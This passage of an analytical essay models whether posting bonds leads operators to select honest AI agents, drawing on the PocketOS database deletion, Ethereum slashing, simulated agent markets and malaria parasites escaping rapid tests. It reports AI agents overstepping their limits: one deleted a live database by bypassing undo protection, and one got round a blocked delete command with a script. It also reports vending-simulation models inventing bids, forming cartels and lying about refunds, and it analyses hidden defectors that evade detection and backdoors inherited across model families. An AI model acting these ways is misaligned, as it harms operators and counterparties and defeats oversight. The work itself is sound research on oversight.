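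The third case occurred in April 2026, when a coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in the coding tool Cursor, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), and the outage lasted 30 hours. PocketOS kept its data with the cloud provider Railway, whose *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) explains that the agent had found a long-lived token, a kind of password for programs, on a developer's machine.

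Railway already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website. Abdelwahab writes on the company's blog that the agent bypassed this by using an older API endpoint that deleted data immediately. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48 hours to that endpoint. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) adds that Railway was also reconsidering how much a single token should allow, and that neither Cursor nor Anthropic appeared to have commented. None of these accounts mentions PocketOS changing its model.

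In all three cases somebody changed what an agent could reach or undo, and there is no sign that anybody replaced the model. This was probably sensible. If one command can destroy a live database and its backups, the database is at risk from any model or tired engineer. Limiting access also let the operators keep what they valued in the agent, which for Grigorev was the time it saved.

The restaurant group can reason in the same way, because switching models has to beat the best other remedy as well as inaction. Suppose the group spends $500 on a setup where a separate instance negotiates with each supplier and a simple program picks the lowest price. No instance then receives quotes from more than one supplier, so none can show one supplier's price to another. This prevents such leaks whichever model the group rents, so even a $10,000 bond gives it no further reason to switch.

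The remedy has to remove the agent's access, because a rule against particular actions may not stop it. Grigorev told Rootly about a post describing how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was blocked from using the usual command for deleting files and wrote a script that deleted them anyway.

These cases probably exaggerate how often operators keep their models. A deleted database makes news and has an obvious technical fix, while a firm that quietly drops a model after a few bad weeks has little reason to report it. The deletions were also blunders rather than broken agreements. Limiting an agent's access protects a quote more easily than it protects many other promises, because the agent needs the information or authority it could misuse to keep them.

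### What Ethereum validators did

Ethereum provides a longer record of what operators do when software costs them their collateral. The people and companies that run the network lock up its currency, ether (ETH), as collateral for *validators*, accounts that software uses to vote on new blocks of transactions. If a validator signs two conflicting votes, the network *slashes* it, taking part of its collateral and expelling it. By June 2026 the network had slashed 573 validators in 151 events, according to Rated's statistics page, *Slashings*.

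The operators mostly kept their software. In October 2023 the staking company Launchnodes had trouble at one data centre and started backup machines at another without fully shutting down the first set. Both sets signed votes for the same validators, and the network slashed 20 of them. Lido's *Post Mortem* (2023) put the expected cost at about 28.7 ETH, including missed earnings. Launchnodes wiped the old servers and reinstalled the same signing program, this time with its built-in protection against double voting turned on. The company's other 2,562 validators were running again by the next morning. It paid most of the loss within a day and promised to cover the rest.

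In September 2025 Ethereum slashed 40 validators in one day. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* reports that one of them lost about 0.3 ETH, then worth roughly $1,300. According to SSV Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2025), 39 belonged to the company Ankr, which had accidentally started a second copy of them during maintenance. SSV Labs, whose software had been running the first copy, told its users they did not need to change anything. EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025) also attributes the slashing to operator error and recommends no action.

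Lido pools people's ether and distributes it among professional operators. Like the restaurant group, it can drop an operator that loses money. In April 2023 the network slashed 11 validators run by a company called RockLogic, and Lido had to decide whether to drop the company. Lido's *April Slashing Incident* lists six possible responses, including doing nothing, a warning, a temporary limit on growth and permanent removal. Lido had already capped RockLogic at 5,800 validators, slightly more than it was running. A fund set aside for slashing covered the loss, RockLogic improved its procedures and equipment, and a fault in the software that managed its keys was fixed. In August, 97.5% of the votes favoured lifting the cap once a new group of operators had caught up.

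A cap on growth exerts slight selection pressure, because other operators can expand while the capped one cannot. The cap did not hold RockLogic back for long, though. Rated lists the company with 7,050 validators in 2026, and Launchnodes with 7,051. Kraken, which has had more validators slashed than any other operator (108), still runs more than 22,000. Ankr has only 237, but it is unclear from these figures whether slashing contributed to that.

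Validators are an imperfect comparison, because most of these losses came from people running the same validator in two places, and different software might not have prevented them. An operator would have more reason to replace a model if its own tendency to break agreements caused the loss. Even so, when the software was at fault, as with RockLogic's key manager, it was repaired rather than replaced.

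Operators therefore seem to rarely replace a model after a loss. They tend to look for the cheapest change that will prevent another one, which is usually a change to their own procedures. A bond is more likely to change which model an operator uses if breaches keep happening and no limit on the model's access will stop them.

Collateral may also have more influence when the operator has to choose a new model anyway. If a developer retires the restaurant group's old model, the group will pay to set up a new one whichever developer it chooses, so the $3,000 setup cost no longer favours the old developer. If the managers expect that developer's next model to leak as often as its last, even a $5,000 bond gives them a reason to choose another developer, worth $2,250 over six months.

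## When do forfeitures select for honest models?

Operators choosing between models usually compare what each one earns, and forfeitures are only part of that total. A leak that costs the restaurant group its bond also lowers the price it pays for cheese. Whether a bond scheme moves operators towards honest models or leaky ones depends on whether the forfeited bond or the gain from the leak is larger, and on who receives the gain.

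### Who receives the gain

Suppose a model defects *d* times a month and its operator receives the gain. Each defection brings in *g* and costs *qF* on average, so the model's defections add

*d* × (*g* − *qF*)

to the operator's monthly profit. If *qF* is larger than *g*, this is negative, and a model earns more the less it defects. If *g* is larger, the worst cheat earns the most. Profit therefore favours honesty only when *q* × *F* > *g*. This is the deterrence condition again, although the bond deters no agent here. It returns because operators now make the comparison that a self-interested agent would have made.

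With a $1,000 gain per leak and a $5,000 bond, a model that leaks twice a month costs its operator an average of $500 a month if suppliers detect a quarter of the leaks. If they detect only a tenth, the same model brings in an extra $1,000 a month on average. Managers see a low food bill, keep the model and recommend it to friends in the trade, even if they don't know why the bill is low. An operator could drop any model that forfeits a bond, whatever it earns, but less scrupulous competitors would then have lower costs and, as in Alchian's argument about firms, be more likely to survive.

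The calculation changes if the agent keeps the gain for itself. Suppose the competitor rewards the leak with $1,000 of computing credit, which the agent spends on its own project, while the restaurant group pays the usual price for its cheese. The group gets nothing from the leak and may still lose its bond, so each leak lowers its profit by *qF* on average, or $250 at a 5% chance of detection. Deterring an agent that wanted the credit would take a bond of more than $20,000, but any bond makes the leaky model less profitable than an equally capable honest one.

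If the operator receives only a share *s* of the gain, honesty is more profitable when *q* × *F* > *s* × *g*. A group that gets a fifth of the $1,000 would need a bond of more than $4,000 at the same 5% chance of detection.

Collateral therefore selects most easily against agents that cheat for themselves, and least easily against agents that cheat on their operator's behalf, as Hendrycks expects the agents of unscrupulous companies to do. An agent that cheats for itself is harder to select against if it can spend its gains on running more copies of itself, because the gains then help it to spread. A small bond may also favour honesty without changing anybody's choice of model. For example, if a model leaks once a month at an average cost of $250, the group would need a year to recover the $3,000 cost of switching.

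### When the dishonest model is better at its job

Suppose the leaky model also earns the operator *c* more each month by legitimate means, perhaps because it is a better negotiator. If the alternative never defects, the honest model is the more profitable one only when

*F* > (*g* + *c*/*d*) / *q*.

Suppose a model leaks once a month and saves the group an extra $300 a month through honest bargaining. At a 25% chance of detection, the $5,000 bond makes its leaks cost a net $250 a month, so the group is still $50 a month better off with the leaky model. The bond would have to exceed $5,200 to make the group worse off. If the model leaks only once every four months, its honest savings come to $1,200 per leak, and the bond would have to exceed $8,800. Rarer leaks require a larger bond because each forfeiture must offset more months of honest savings.

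A simulated business offers some evidence that capable models can also be the ones that break agreements. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a benchmark in which a model runs a vending-machine company for a simulated year. Andon Labs, which created the benchmark, also ran a version in which several models competed, each instructed to make more money than the others. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5, made by Anthropic, invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. It also finished with a record average balance of $11,182, so an operator who chose by final balance would have chosen it.

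It is less clear whether the misconduct earned the money. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that an earlier Claude model behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, but gives another possible reason for the lower earnings. At its highest effort setting, the model wrote about five times as much reasoning as its predecessor, so it had to condense its working memory more than twice as often and may have forgotten things. If so, an honest model with a better memory might have done just as well.

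### How far one round moves the average

The sign of *qF* − *g* gives the direction of selection but not its size. For that, animal and plant breeders use a short formula, the breeder's equation:

response = heritability × selection differential.

The selection differential is the difference between the average of the individuals chosen as parents and the average of the whole population. Heritability is the fraction of that difference that reappears in their offspring. The response is the resulting change in the population average from one generation to the next.

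Suppose the models now in use defect in 4% of their deals on average, and the ones that operators retain defect in 3%. The selection differential is one percentage point. If developers build the next round of models from the retained ones and half the difference carries over, the response is half a point and the next round averages 3.5%. The average would be 3% if the whole difference carried over and 4% if none of it did, in which case the benefit of switching models would not last.

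The differential is small when operators replace few models. If they drop only the worst tenth, which defect in 8% of deals, the average defection rate falls from about 4% to about 3.6%. If half of that difference carries over, the next round averages about 3.8%. Repeating the process helps only while the models still differ in how often they defect.

Luck also reduces the response to selection, because some retained models have only avoided detection so far, and their successors won't inherit that luck. An operator that predicted the improvement from the retained models' records would therefore overestimate it.

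### What a successor inherits

Heritability is highest when one restaurant group copies another's model and instructions. Nearly everything then carries over, as long as the work is similar.

Related models also have a lot in common. *Inherited Weights* (2026) defines a family as a set of models with a shared pretrained ancestor, the model a developer first trains on a huge body of text. Fine-tuning, which is further training for particular uses, typically changes only a small fraction of the information in the weights. Descendants keep much of the ancestor's knowledge and many of its associations and opinions. They can also keep backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. If the group replaces one fine-tuned model with another from the same family, it may get back some of what it was trying to drop, and it won't be able to tell from the new product name.

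Training data can also carry a habit from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the frequent goblin metaphors in the company's models to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The habit spread to responses without the Nerdy setting, and the training data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples of it. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4.

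Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a trait through ten generations of language models, which is the closest thing to a measurement of heritability in such models. They fine-tuned a small open model to prefer owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and threw out every sequence that contained words. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on only the remaining numbers, had that copy write numbers to train the next one, and so on. When asked to choose an animal, the original model never mentioned owls, while the fine-tuned model always did. The next model mentioned them 55.6% of the time, and the tenth generation 21.1%.

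So a little over half of the habit survived the first step, and on average about nine-tenths of what remained survived each later one. These rates are probably high, since all the successors started from the same base model, and Vo and colleagues chose two of their three lineages because an unusually large share of the numbers passed the filter. The trait could also be hidden. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, although its internal activity still differed from the original model's in the same direction as that of the first owl-loving model. An operator who tested a successor under one set of instructions might wrongly conclude that it had not inherited a fault.

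A developer's models may resemble one another for commercial reasons too. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that companies revise the written specifications for their models in small steps, because many people have to agree to any change and customers have built software around the existing behaviour. It predicts that narrow, easily noticed habits will be the easiest to train away. It also observes that models do not yet behave consistently towards outsiders who are not their users, a group that includes the cheese supplier. Keeping promises to suppliers may therefore be less heritable than refusing dangerous requests, which developers have spent years standardising.

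Models from the same company can behave very differently. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had all used tactics such as forming cartels and lying about refunds, whereas Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive negotiating returned in a later model, Fable 5. It told a supplier about a cheaper competing quote that did not exist, and it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. An operator that rewarded Opus 4.8's good conduct by staying with Anthropic would not have got the same conduct from Fable 5.

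Faults in the operator's setup, such as a manager's order to use every quote as leverage, remain when a model is replaced, so they also reduce the response to selection. Cattle breeders face a similar problem with cows that give more milk only because they are better fed, since their calves don't inherit the feed. Suppose managers' instructions account for half of the one-point difference between the retained models and the average. Only half a point then comes from the models themselves, and if half of that carries over, the next round of models defects in 3.75% of deals instead of 3.5%.

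Good instructions can spread, however, if operators copy them from one another. Selection then acts on the instructions and can change how agents behave even if every operator keeps the same model.

### Twenty agents in a market

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues tested this kind of selection directly in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026). In each of 25 rounds, they gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem, such as multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking off and differed only in their system prompts. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

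In one market, an agent paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In another, wrong answers carried no fine, but the agent paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace each one, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Sonnet write a variation of its prompt. A third condition had no money. In each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with altered copies of randomly chosen survivors.

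Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times. They never told the agents about the payments and gave them no feedback or memory, so the fines could not deter the agents.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding agents with descendants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 of 20 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 of 20 |
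| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 of 20 |

In the market with fines, an agent with 37% accuracy lost an average of 215 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. An agent needed 80% accuracy to break even, and by the end the average agent was well above that. In the token market, an agent had to answer in fewer than 100 tokens to make a profit. The average answer was still 160 tokens long in the last round, so most agents there were probably still heading for bankruptcy. About two agents a round failed in the token market, compared with 0.74 in the market with fines.

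As one would expect, the surviving prompts from the market with fines included "Double-check your calculations", and those from the token market included "Silence is mandatory".

Accuracy also rose by 29 points in the condition without selection, perhaps because Sonnet tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. With only ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant, but if it was real, about half of the 57-point improvement to 94% in the market with fines would have happened without any fines. The fall to 10% in the token market is stronger evidence for selection, because it went against any tendency for accuracy to rise without selection.

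The two markets are opposite extremes of the condition for the direction of selection. The market with fines did not charge for tokens, so a careless answer saved the agent nothing (*g* was zero) and any fine favoured care. In the token market, *F* was zero because errors were free, so any saving favoured carelessness. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest trying a market that charges for both, and their averages allow a rough prediction. The final agents in the market with fines wrote 283 more tokens per answer than those in the token market and were wrong 84 percentage points less often. If tokens cost one unit each, a fine would have to exceed about 337 units (283 / 0.84) before the careful agents earned more than the careless ones.

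All the agents had the same weights, so an operator that rented Sonnet with one of the silent prompts and then dropped it for bad arithmetic would have been wrong to blame the model.

The experiment leaves out much of what makes selection by collateral difficult. The researchers could check every answer immediately, whereas a supplier may never learn of a leak. They also automatically removed bankrupt agents and copied profitable ones, while the Ethereum and database cases suggest that real operators tend to keep their software and repair something else. The agents never dealt with one another, and the study used only one model and one type of task. The researchers had also adjusted some of the settings during a pilot. Getting a sum wrong is also different from breaking a promise. The result does establish that penalties can change how a population behaves when none of its members knows about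 them, provided somebody keeps replacing bankrupt agents with copies of profitable ones.

Bankruptcy can improve more complicated work too. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents with different prompts bid for the right to perform the next step of a task, and each winner pays the agent that acted before it. Agents that run out of money are removed, and rich ones supply prompts for new agents. On a set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 15.9% to an average of 43.9%, and to 57.0% in the best run. Every new agent automatically outbids its rivals the first time it is eligible to act, so it gets at least one trial. A bond scheme could also guarantee new models a trial, since operators otherwise have little reason to try a model with no record.

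### Traits without a price

In the token market, agents that wrote less also calculated less well, so accuracy collapsed even though nobody paid agents to be wrong. Across all 1,751 agents in the three conditions, the correlation between accuracy and token count was 0.82. Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits, and selection on one also changes the other.

A bond has a similar weakness because it penalizes only breaches that an adjudicator confirms. If the models that leak least are also the least forthcoming in general, operators that select against leaks would end up with agents that tell their own managers less, and they would not forfeit the bond for it. Selecting against leaks could also favor honest models, if models that keep quotes confidential tend to keep their other promises.

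It is hard to know in advance which links exist. Pilgrim and colleagues chose theirs because models were already known to do better at mathematics when they write out their reasoning. They expect many others, and cite the finding that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in areas unrelated to code. Operators in a bond scheme would therefore need to keep measuring things the bond doesn't cover, such as whether managers get honest answers.

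Selection in the token market also quickly reduced the variety of agents. In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder. If something similar happened among restaurant groups, few alternatives would be left to select from when someone discovered a fault that had never led to a forfeited bond.

### When one agent's gain is another's loss

An arithmetic test can't capture the harm that leaking a quote does to the supplier. Other experiments let payoffs decide which agents spread in games where each player can gain at the others' expense. In an early one, Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), the more successful half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those built on GPT-4o. Both models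 are now well out of date. Pilgrim and colleagues add that, because the experiment had no condition without selection, the changes might reflect a bias in how new agents wrote their strategies.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao et al., 2026) simulated 512 people who each chose an AI model and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited. After each set of games, everyone compared results with a randomly chosen person and was more likely to copy that person's choices if that person had scored higher. In groups of 64 players, selfishness took over in all three games, and total welfare fell to between 4% and 23% of the way from the worst outcome to the best. In groups of four, welfare ended between 57% and 91% of the way.

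In one of the games, players in larger groups have more to gain by not contributing. Each player can keep one point or put it into a common fund, which is doubled and divided equally among everyone. In a group of four, a contributor gets half a point back, so keeping the point gains the player half a point. In a group of 64, a contributor gets back about 0.03 points, so keeping the point gains about 0.97. No penalty offset that gain, so *F* was zero. Willis and colleagues suggest that size also matters because small groups sometimes consist entirely of public-spirited players, who then do very well and attract imitators.

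With suitable rules, the same kind of selection can increase cooperation. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four such games, first without any help and then with mechanisms that game theorists have devised to make cooperation worthwhile. On a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates), the average score without a mechanism was 7%. They calculated that if users kept moving to the models that earned more than average, this score would fall to 2% after 1,000 steps.

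With mechanisms in place, selection raised the score instead. It rose from 59% to 99% when the same players met repeatedly, from 70% to 100% when they could delegate their decisions to a mediator, and from 80% to 100% when they could sign contracts that made payments depend on each player's actions.

The contracts are the closest of these to collateral. In Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. A contract that makes any defector transfer more than one point to the other player therefore removes the advantage. This is the condition *q* × *F* > *g* when detection is certain (*q* = 1) and the gain is one point (*g* = 1).

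GPT-4o illustrates how the rules change what selection rewards. It was the only model that often cooperated without a mechanism, and selection drove out cooperative models like it. It also did badly with the mechanisms, because it often failed to take advantage of them.

*CoopEval* is weaker evidence than Pilgrim's markets for selection without deterrence. The models knew the rules and were told to maximise their own points, so the prospect of losing points deterred many of them before any selection. Selection then favoured the models that responded best to the rules. Showing players each other's past conduct was also much less effective, with scores between 23% and 32%, and Tewolde and colleagues could not run the selection calculation for that mechanism. Publishing a list of forfeitures may therefore do less for cooperation among agents than one might hope, although operators could still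 use it to choose models.

The outcome can also depend on which agents are common at the start. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave agents cooperative, deceptive or purely profit-seeking instructions and had them write programs that could read one another's code. In a coin-collecting game, the profit-seekers displaced the other two types. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable. A bond might therefore keep honest models common if it is introduced while they still are, but fail to bring them back once they have become rare.

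Mistakes make cooperation harder to sustain. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four recent models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then simulated selection in populations of 12. When the three kinds of strategy started in equal numbers, cooperation was the most common winner in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompting style. When eight of the 12 players started out aggressive, aggression would have won 67% of the time by chance, but it won less often than that in every combination. When each move also had a 10% chance of being flipped, aggression won up to 77% of the time.

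An adjudicator's errors could do similar damage to a bond scheme, because honest models lose part of their advantage if they sometimes forfeit bonds for leaks they did not commit. If they forfeit bonds with probability *e* in deals where a leaky model would have leaked, the condition becomes (*q* − *e*) × *F* > *g*. At 25% detection and 5% false findings, a $1,000 gain would require a bond of more than $5,000 instead of $4,000.

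Larger sums do not by themselves favour honesty. In the standard model of imitation that *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) uses as a baseline, multiplying every payoff by the same number makes selection stronger, and if nothing penalises defection, unconditional defectors take over. Similarly, if the restaurant groups' agents move from $1,000 discounts to $10,000 ones and the bonds also grow tenfold, the sign of *qF* − *g* stays the same. A bond that was too small is still too small, and operators now gain ten times as much by choosing the leaky model.

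## Does removing caught models leave honest models or uncaught ones?

In the examples so far, every leaky model had the same chance of detection, but models may leak in different ways. One purchasing model might forward a supplier's quote to a competitor with the letterhead still on it. Another might only hint that a price under $4,000 would win the order. The supplier can trace the forwarded quote but will probably never learn of the hint.

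An *overt defector* is a model that defects and often causes its operator to forfeit the bond. A *hidden defector* also defects but rarely causes a forfeit, whether or not it is trying to conceal anything.

### Three types of model

Suppose 1,000 restaurant groups each run one model, drawn at random from a pool that is 60% honest models, 30% overt defectors and 10% hidden defectors. Every defector leaks one quote a month. Suppliers detect half of the overt defectors' leaks and 2% of the hidden defectors' leaks, and a group drops its model after a single forfeiture (sooner than most real operators would). Groups also change models for reasons unrelated to forfeitures, such as a developer retiring an old version. This ordinary turnover, *r*, is 0.1 a month.

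A model that defects *d* times a month therefore goes out of use at a monthly rate of *r* + *dq*, which is 0.1 for honest models, 0.6 for overt defectors and 0.12 for hidden ones. On average, a group keeps an honest model for ten months, a hidden defector for a little over eight, and an overt defector for less than two.

Each departure makes room for a new random draw from the pool. The mix of models stops changing when each type gains as many places a month as it loses. A type with pool share *p* gains places in proportion to *p*, and loses them in proportion to its share of the models in use times its removal rate. Its long-run share is therefore proportional to

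*p* / (*r* + *dq*).

This gives 0.6/0.1 = 6 for honest models, 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for overt defectors and 0.1/0.12 = 0.83 for hidden defectors. Dividing each figure by their total of 7.33 gives shares of about 82%, 7% and 11%.

Suppliers are much better off. The 1,000 groups' models now leak about 182 quotes a month, down 55% from 400. But forfeitures have fallen by 76%, from 152 a month to 36, so the forfeiture record overstates the improvement. Hidden defectors' share of all defectors has risen from 25% to 62.5%, which makes a typical leak harder to detect, and only 20% of leaks now lead to a forfeiture, down from 38%. A trade association that still assumed the 38% rate would infer about 96 leaks from 36 forfeitures, roughly half the true number.

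Undetected leaks also fall, from 248 a month to about 145, because half of the overt defectors' leaks used to go undetected. But the number of hidden defectors rises from 100 to 114, as they fill some of the places that overt defectors leave. On these figures, suppliers' total losses would rise only if a hidden defector's leak cost them more than 17 times as much as an overt defector's.

### Hidden defectors against honest models

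Honest models take over far more of the vacant places than hidden defectors do. Among the models in use, the ratio of hidden defectors to honest models is

(pool share of hidden defectors / pool share of honest models) × *r* / (*r* + *dq*).

The last fraction is never more than 1, because hidden defectors undergo the same ordinary turnover as honest models, plus occasional forfeitures. In the example, the ratio falls from 16.7 hidden defectors per 100 honest models to 13.9. If suppliers never detected a hidden defector's leaks, *q* would be zero and the ratio would stay at 16.7. Replacement from a fixed pool therefore cannot raise the ratio. It leaves mostly honest models in use, with a smaller group of defectors that mostly go uncaught.

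When detection is rare, removing caught models can't lower the ratio of hidden defectors to honest models much either. The ratio stays almost as high as it was in the original pool, so suppliers depend on which models developers put in that pool.

The result assumes that honest models don't go out of use faster than hidden defectors. False accusations don't necessarily violate this assumption, because a dishonest supplier who invents leaks will presumably accuse both types equally often, which adds the same amount to both removal rates. But suppose hidden defectors leave such tidy records that adjudicators always clear them of false charges. Honest models would then lose their whole advantage if they forfeited just 0.02 bonds a month by mistake.

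Ordinary turnover also matters, because each routine upgrade can replace a group's honest model with a bad one. If turnover were 2% a month instead of 10%, honest models would make up about 91% of those in use and hidden defectors under 8%.

### Copying the models that earn most

Operators can copy one another instead of choosing at random from a pool. If they copied without regard to earnings, hidden defectors would still become less common relative to honest models, because the defectors go out of use slightly faster.

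Managers are more likely to copy the groups with the lowest food bills. If each leak gains $1,000 and the bond is $5,000, an overt defector's leaks cost its operator an average of $1,500 a month, while a hidden defector's leaks bring in an average of $900. A hidden defector therefore looks like a better purchasing agent than an honest model with the same skills.

Hidden defectors can spread even if managers prefer them only slightly. An honest model stays in use 1.2 times as long as a hidden defector, so hidden defectors spread if managers copy each one more than 1.2 times as often as each honest model. If every new model were a copy of one already in use, this preference would eventually leave only hidden defectors.

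More realistically, managers would fill some vacancies from the pool and others by copying. Suppose they fill half each way, never copy an overt defector, and copy each hidden defector twice as often as each honest model. Hidden defectors then reach about 27% of the models in use, or 38 for every 100 honest ones.

A developer may also replace a caught model with a version that leaks just as often but in ways that are harder to trace, either by chance or because the developer trained it against the test that caught the last one. If such versions replaced all the overt defectors, the pool would be 60% honest models and 40% hidden defectors. Forfeitures would almost disappear, but suppliers would lose nearly as many quotes as they did before anyone posted a bond.

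| Long-run result for 1,000 operators | Honest | Overt | Hidden | Leaks a month | Forfeitures a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any selection | 600 | 300 | 100 | 400 | 152 |
| Replacement from the fixed pool | 818 | 68 | 114 | 182 | 36 |
| Half of replacements copy profitable models | 704 | 30 | 266 | 296 | 20 |
| New versions make every defector hidden | 643 | 0 | 357 | 357 | 7 |

After the starting position, forfeitures fall and leaks rise from each row to the next. Someone who saw only the forfeitures would judge the last arrangement the best.

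### Malaria parasites that a test cannot see

Health workers have accidentally produced this kind of selection by treating only the infections that a particular test could detect. Every strain of malaria or chlamydia infects people, so none corresponds to an honest model. Testing could therefore change only the balance between strains the tests detect and strains they miss.

Most rapid malaria tests in Africa detect HRP2, a protein that the parasite *Plasmodium falciparum* releases into the blood. Some parasites have lost the *hrp2* gene and make no HRP2, so the test can be negative even when the patient is seriously ill. Ethiopia requires a positive result, from a rapid test or a microscope, before treatment. A patient with a false negative may go home untreated, and mosquitoes can then carry the parasite to other people.

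Feleke, Reichert and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia* (2021). In 2017 and 2018 they enrolled 12,572 people with malaria symptoms at 108 health facilities near Ethiopia's borders with Eritrea, Sudan and South Sudan. Each person had two rapid tests from the same fingerprick. Both tests could detect HRP2, and one could also detect LDH, an enzyme the parasite makes whether or not it has the *hrp2* gene.

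At least one test found *falciparum* malaria in 2,714 people. In 361 of them, or 13.3%, only the LDH line appeared. Feleke and colleagues then analysed the genes in a subset of these samples and found that about 73% of the parasites had lost *hrp2*. Multiplying the two percentages gives their estimate that HRP2 tests would miss 9.7% of cases because of the missing gene. The figure was 14.9% in the Tigray region and 1.1% in Gambella. The World Health Organization advises countries to switch tests when this figure exceeds 5%.

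A single survey cannot show a trend, but the parasites' DNA gave some evidence of their history. Over time, sexual reproduction mixes a mutation with many different stretches of neighbouring DNA. The neighbouring DNA was almost identical among parasites that had lost *hrp2*, but varied greatly among those that still had the gene. Feleke and colleagues concluded that the deletion had recently spread from a single origin under strong selection, probably because of testing and treatment.

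However, the tests did not create the deletion. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* (Woldearegai, Krüger and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of 74 usable blood samples stored from before HRP2 tests were in wide use, two contained parasites that lacked both *hrp2* and a related gene, *hrp3*. The samples came from other parts of the country, and two cases are too few to establish a starting rate, but they do show that parasites the tests could miss were already circulating.

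Another 21 of the 74 samples lacked only *hrp3*. Many HRP2 tests also react to the protein that *hrp3* produces, so a parasite that has lost only *hrp2* may still test positive. A parasite that has lost only *hrp3* can still be detected, but it will be hidden if it later loses *hrp2* too. A hidden defector could arise in the same way. For example, models might become terser for reasons unrelated to bonds, leaving an adjudicator fewer messages to read if a later version starts to leak.

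### Where the malaria story does not fit

Testing alone doesn't explain the deletions, because they aren't most common where health workers rely on the tests most. *Local variability in Pfhrp2 and Pfhrp3 gene deletions prevalence*, a review published in May 2026, pools surveys from 2015 to 2024 and puts the prevalence of *hrp2* deletions at 35% in the Americas, 9% in Africa and 3% in Asia. Treatment decisions in South America have never commonly depended on rapid tests, so something else, not yet identified, must have favoured the deletions there.

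In Kenya, *hrp2* deletions remained rare after the national rollout of HRP2 tests in 2012. Kivecu, Mobegi and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence of Plasmodium falciparum pfhrp2 and pfhrp3 gene deletions*, compared stored samples from before and after the rollout. They found no *hrp2* deletions among 93 samples from 2003 to 2005, and one among 224 from 2013 to 2017. HRP2 tests gave a false negative for 21 of the later samples, but all 21 still had the *hrp2* gene.

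The evidence from Equatorial Guinea is harder to interpret. In *Evolution of pfhrp2 and pfhrp3 deletions in Equatorial Guinea*, Molina-de la Fuente, Pacheco and colleagues (2024) analysed 566 samples from two provinces, collected in two periods about 18 years apart. Deletions existed in both provinces before the tests arrived in 2012, and by 2019 they had reached about 15% in the mainland province of Litoral. On the island of Bioko, *hrp2* deletions rose less, and the rise was not statistically significant, even though people there used the tests more. The earlier Litoral samples also came from sick young children and the later ones from people without symptoms, so the two groups may have differed for other reasons.

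*Global risk of selection and spread of Plasmodium falciparum histidine-rich protein 2* (Watson, Tran and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation. In its simulations, selection for the deletion depended most on how common malaria is, and was markedly stronger where fewer than 20% of young children carry the parasite. Where malaria is very common, people build up immunity, so many infections cause no symptoms and nobody tests for them. A parasite there gains little from being undetectable. Likewise, if suppliers never investigate a certain kind of deal, models that defect openly would do as well in it as models that hide their defection.

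Watson and colleagues also fitted their simulation to surveys from Eritrea and Ethiopia. They estimated that, apart from the effect of testing, a parasite without *hrp2* contributes 96.4% as much to new infections each day as an ordinary one, but they caution that this rests on a handful of surveys. If the estimate is right, parasites with the deletion should slowly become less common once health workers stop using HRP2 tests.

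Data from Eritrea provide a rough check. *Major Threat to Malaria Control Programs by Plasmodium falciparum Lacking Histidine-Rich Protein* (Berhane, Anderson and colleagues, 2018) reported the deletion in 31 of 50 patients at two hospitals in March 2016, and HRP2 tests missed all 31. The government withdrew the tests that year. *Epidemiology of mutant Plasmodium falciparum parasites lacking histidine-rich protein 2/3 genes* (Mihreteab, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reported the deletion in 9.4% of 715 samples from 2019.

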